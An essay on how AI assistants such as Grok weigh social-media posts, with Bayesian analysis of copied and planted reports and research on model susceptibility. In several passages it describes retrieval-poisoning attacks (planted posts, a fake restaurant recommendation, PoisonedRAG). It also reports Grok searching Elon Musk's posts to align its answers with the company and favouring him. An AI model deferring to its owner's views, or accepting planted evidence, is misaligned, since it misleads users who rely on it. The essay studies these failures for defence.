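Suppose Grok tells a passenger that the ferry has engine trouble and links to a post that reports it and has 5,000 likes. The ferry may still be running normally, even though the post is relevant, popular and correctly cited.

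A search engine measures relevance by comparing a post with the query, so "the ferry is running" and "the ferry isn't running" can score equally well. Likes show that people enjoyed a post or agreed with it, but few of those people will have checked whether the ferry was running. Zhang and colleagues likewise cautioned that a page's frequency in an agent's searches shows its reach, not its credibility.

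A correct citation shows only where a claim came from. In one WARP test, a research agent recommended Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant near Austin, and cited the Reddit page with the planted sentence. In a real attack, a reader who followed the link would find the recommendation there, but could also see that it came from a stranger's comment.

Grok often gives readers no source to examine. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren used a language model to classify Grok's answers to people who asked it to check posts in January and February 2026. Of the answers, 30.4% named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict without any evidence.

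Vague references can make a false claim sound well supported. NewsGuard found that Perplexity's account on X cited "multiple credible reports" for a false claim that China had flown military aid to Iran in June 2025. Grok's account also rated the claim true. Even when several reports exist, they may all trace back to one person.

### What ten posts are worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, multiply the odds by this ratio:

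odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the odds of a ferry breakdown on any given morning are 1 to 100, or about 1%. A post reporting a breakdown is three times likelier to appear if the ferry really has broken down. One such post raises the odds to 3 to 100. The effect of ten depends on where they came from:

| Source of the ten posts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a breakdown |
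|---|---|---|
| Ten independent witnesses | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 99.8% |
| One witness, copied nine times | 3 | 2.9% |
| An attacker who would publish them either way | 1 | 1.0% |

Witnesses are independent if their mistakes have no common cause. People who copy a post would copy it whether or not its author was right, so the copies add no evidence to the first post. If an attacker posts that a ferry has broken down, and would be equally likely to do so if it were running, the posts don't change the odds of a breakdown. They could even be evidence that the ferry is running if the attacker owns a water taxi, since the owner has more reason to invent a breakdown on a day when the ferry is running.

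A reader rarely knows which row of the table applies, and even a small chance of an attack destroys most of the value of agreement. Suppose ten independent posts would appear half the time if the ferry had broken down, and 59,049 times less often if it hadn't. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that an attacker has faked ten posts, whatever the ferry is doing. The likelihood ratio is then

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 / 59,049) ≈ 50

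This lowers the probability of a breakdown from 99.8% to about 34%. More posts would add little evidence if the attacker could fake them just as easily.

Many honest posts are only partly independent of one another. For example, several passengers may hear the same announcement and each misunderstand it differently. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the value of such reports when each is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, as 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, as 1.3 if it is 0.6, and as one if they always err together.

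*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a general condition for a report that adds nothing:

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

Here Θ is the fact in question, *Z* is the new report and *R* is the set of reports already read. *I* measures how much someone who has read *R* would learn about Θ from *Z*. The condition doesn't depend on who published the report, so posting a copy from another account doesn't make it new evidence.

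### Why a model can seldom tell these cases apart

To use the right likelihood ratio, a model would need information about how each author learned about the ferry. Short posts seldom include it, and an unknown account may have no useful history to check. Wording is also a poor guide, because honest witnesses to the same event often write similar posts and an attacker can reword copies.

Copies are hard to recognise even among news articles, which are much longer than posts. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 articles nearly duplicated one from another outlet. Its detector caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had shortened and lightly edited, but none of the versions that three language models had reworded.

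A different test checked how many of an article's names were missing from an earlier, similar article. It separated the reworded copies from independent reports almost perfectly, but recognised only 17% of real articles that shared a source with another article. A one-sentence post contains far fewer names to compare.

Metales and colleagues also tested how copies affect a model's judgment. They gave four models false claims about invented people, which the models could not check against their training, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims:

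| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Copied reports made the two small models much more likely to accept claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected each claim or gave no verdict when a note explained that the reports were reprints, but an attacker's posts don't come with such a note. It accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so their answers depended on how the evidence looked.

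*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models gave much less weight to exact repeats. But naming a source changed how much weight they gave a message, even when nothing confirmed that the message came from that source. An attacker could exploit this by claiming to have spoken to the ferry's crew.

Recent models also vary widely in how they use information about independence. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on scenarios that stated where each report came from. Changing whether the reports rested on independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55 and Grok 4.3's by 18, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol relied instead on the sources' track records, and changed its choice every time the researchers swapped them. An unknown account on X has no track record for a model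 to rely on.

An operator could instruct a model to count each source only once, but this can make its answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues tested such an instruction in 744 cases where reports from the same source had unrelated errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it exactly in all of them. Their answers moved further from the correct probability because following the instruction meant discarding useful reports.

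A system can also remove suspected copies before the model reads them. When Metales and colleagues tested this on false claims inserted into real news articles, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied claims and 14% of the reworded ones, down from 57–67%. The method doesn't stop an attacker who writes ten separate false reports, and the researchers leave that problem open.

Asking more models to check the evidence doesn't necessarily help either. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read the same feed and often accepted the same rumour. Acceptance stayed above 50% both when the agents voted and when another model with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

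### What models find convincing

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which features of a text sway a model. They collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages that supported each answer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which answer it gave.

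Wan and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on how closely a paragraph matched the question. Adding an opening line that said the text was about that question made the models considerably more likely to favor the paragraph. Adding scientific references or more confident wording made little difference or reduced its chances. The attackers in PoisonedRAG put the question in front of their text so that a search would find it, and Wan and colleagues' result suggests this may also have made the text more convincing.

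The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. The researchers also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models had little information about who had written each paragraph. When Schuster and colleagues later supplied sources, models preferred some to others, but repetition could reverse the preference. Prompting the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition usually didn't restore their original preferences. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% in one small model.

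Asking a model which evidence is trustworthy does not reliably show which evidence it will follow. Wan and colleagues found little correlation between the paragraphs a model rated as convincing and those it followed. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, a model named one type of source as more trustworthy but favoured the other when the two conflicted.

### How well Grok checks facts

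Many people on X already rely on Grok to weigh this kind of evidence. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Not all such requests are serious, though. The model Wack and Warren used classified 24.4% of their later sample as rhetorical or as containing no question.

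In an early version of the study by Renault and colleagues, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time. Wack and Warren report that in a later version with 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a true or false verdict, it rated 51.4% of posts true, so it wasn't confirming or rejecting everything. In a sample, a Perplexity model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding claims the Perplexity model couldn't resolve. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because both systems search the web and may have relied on the same reports.

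Grok's record on breaking news is worse. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers about the fighting. Kirschenbaum's *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* (2026) recounts that after the Bondi Beach shootings, Grok spent several hours misidentifying Ahmed al-Ahmed, who had disarmed an attacker, as Edward Crabtree.

ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok missed some manipulated material during the 2026 Middle East conflict but answered other questions correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, says Grok may be right more often than wrong overall, but advises against trusting a single answer about a fast-moving story or images of a conflict.

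Readers change their minds in response to these answers. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 people in the United States, fact-checks by language models improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Responses split along party lines when the researchers named Grok as the source, but not when they named Perplexity. The experiment measured changes in belief, which isn't quite the same as trust, and people may react differently to a reply in a heated thread.

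A wrong or uncertain fact-check can also mislead readers. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that people believed true headlines less after a model had labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure about them. An assistant that admits it can't verify the ferry report may therefore make readers more likely to believe the report.

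Grok may also be replacing some of the human fact-checks that readers could compare with its answers. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from earlier trends. Other changes on X could have contributed to the drop.

### When social posts are worth searching

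Social posts sometimes contain information that isn't available anywhere else. A passenger at the harbour may report a cancellation before the ferry company updates its website. An internet provider's customers can explain which menu option reaches a human, even if the provider may prefer not to advertise it. Schuster and colleagues also point out that marginalised people can be more credible than institutions that ignore them.

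Even a fact-checking system may need these posts. Researchers let an AI system write Community Notes for three months and had it search X as well as the web, according to an abstract republished by Human Progress. A post with specific details can be worth much more than the factor of three in the ferry example. For instance, a photograph of today's notice at the harbour is unlikely to exist if the ferry is running, unless someone faked it.

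Fakes are common when people can make money from them. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite images on X in March 2026, as people looked for news of the war in the Gulf. X pays some users based on how much attention their posts get, so they can profit from false footage whether or not anyone believes it.

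The best evidence for restricting sources comes from a study led by Matthew DeVerna at Stanford. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the university's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that even with web search, leading models did poorly on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. They did better when given high-quality, curated evidence. No such evidence exists for very recent events, such as a ferry trip this morning, so the study supports restrictions mainly for subjects that experts have already examined.

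How much an assistant relies on strangers' posts should therefore depend on the question. It has good reason to read them when someone asks whether a road has flooded, but little reason to rely on them for a medicine's maximum dose. Blocking all user-generated content would remove eyewitness accounts along with planted posts. Combining answers from separate posts, as RobustRAG does, keeps the eyewitness accounts but doesn't help in a data void where the attacker has written most of the posts.

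### Who chooses the trusted sources

Restricting a search to trusted sources gives more power to whoever chooses them. In one bad case in July 2025, Grok 4 answered "What do you think?" by searching for Elon Musk's opinions. In a statement that Willison reproduced, xAI said the model ran these searches to align itself with the company.

Willison calls these "from:elonmusk" searches, after the X search operator that limits results to one account. Posts by Musk, who owns the platform, are excellent evidence of what he thinks, but he may be wrong about disputed questions on immigration or war. His views could shape the answer without an outside attacker planting anything.

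xAI's later instruction to rely on independent analysis removed an obvious source of bias, but that analysis still comes from a model that xAI trained. In November 2025, as Kirschenbaum recounts, Grok rated Musk a better role model than Jesus and predicted that he would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk blamed manipulative prompts, while many others suspected the model's training. Kirschenbaum argues that Grok is an instrument for controlling what people on X accept as real. These answers show a bias in Musk's favour, but they don't establish that anyone at xAI intended it.

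A list of established institutions would avoid dependence on one man, but institutions can also be wrong or serve their own interests. Schuster and colleagues conclude that no ranking of sources is right in every context. An operator can at least publish its list and the reasons for its choices, so that outsiders can object. xAI published the prompt changes it made in July 2025. Bias from a search ranking or from training is much harder for outsiders to detect, because they can't read either one the way they can read a prompt.
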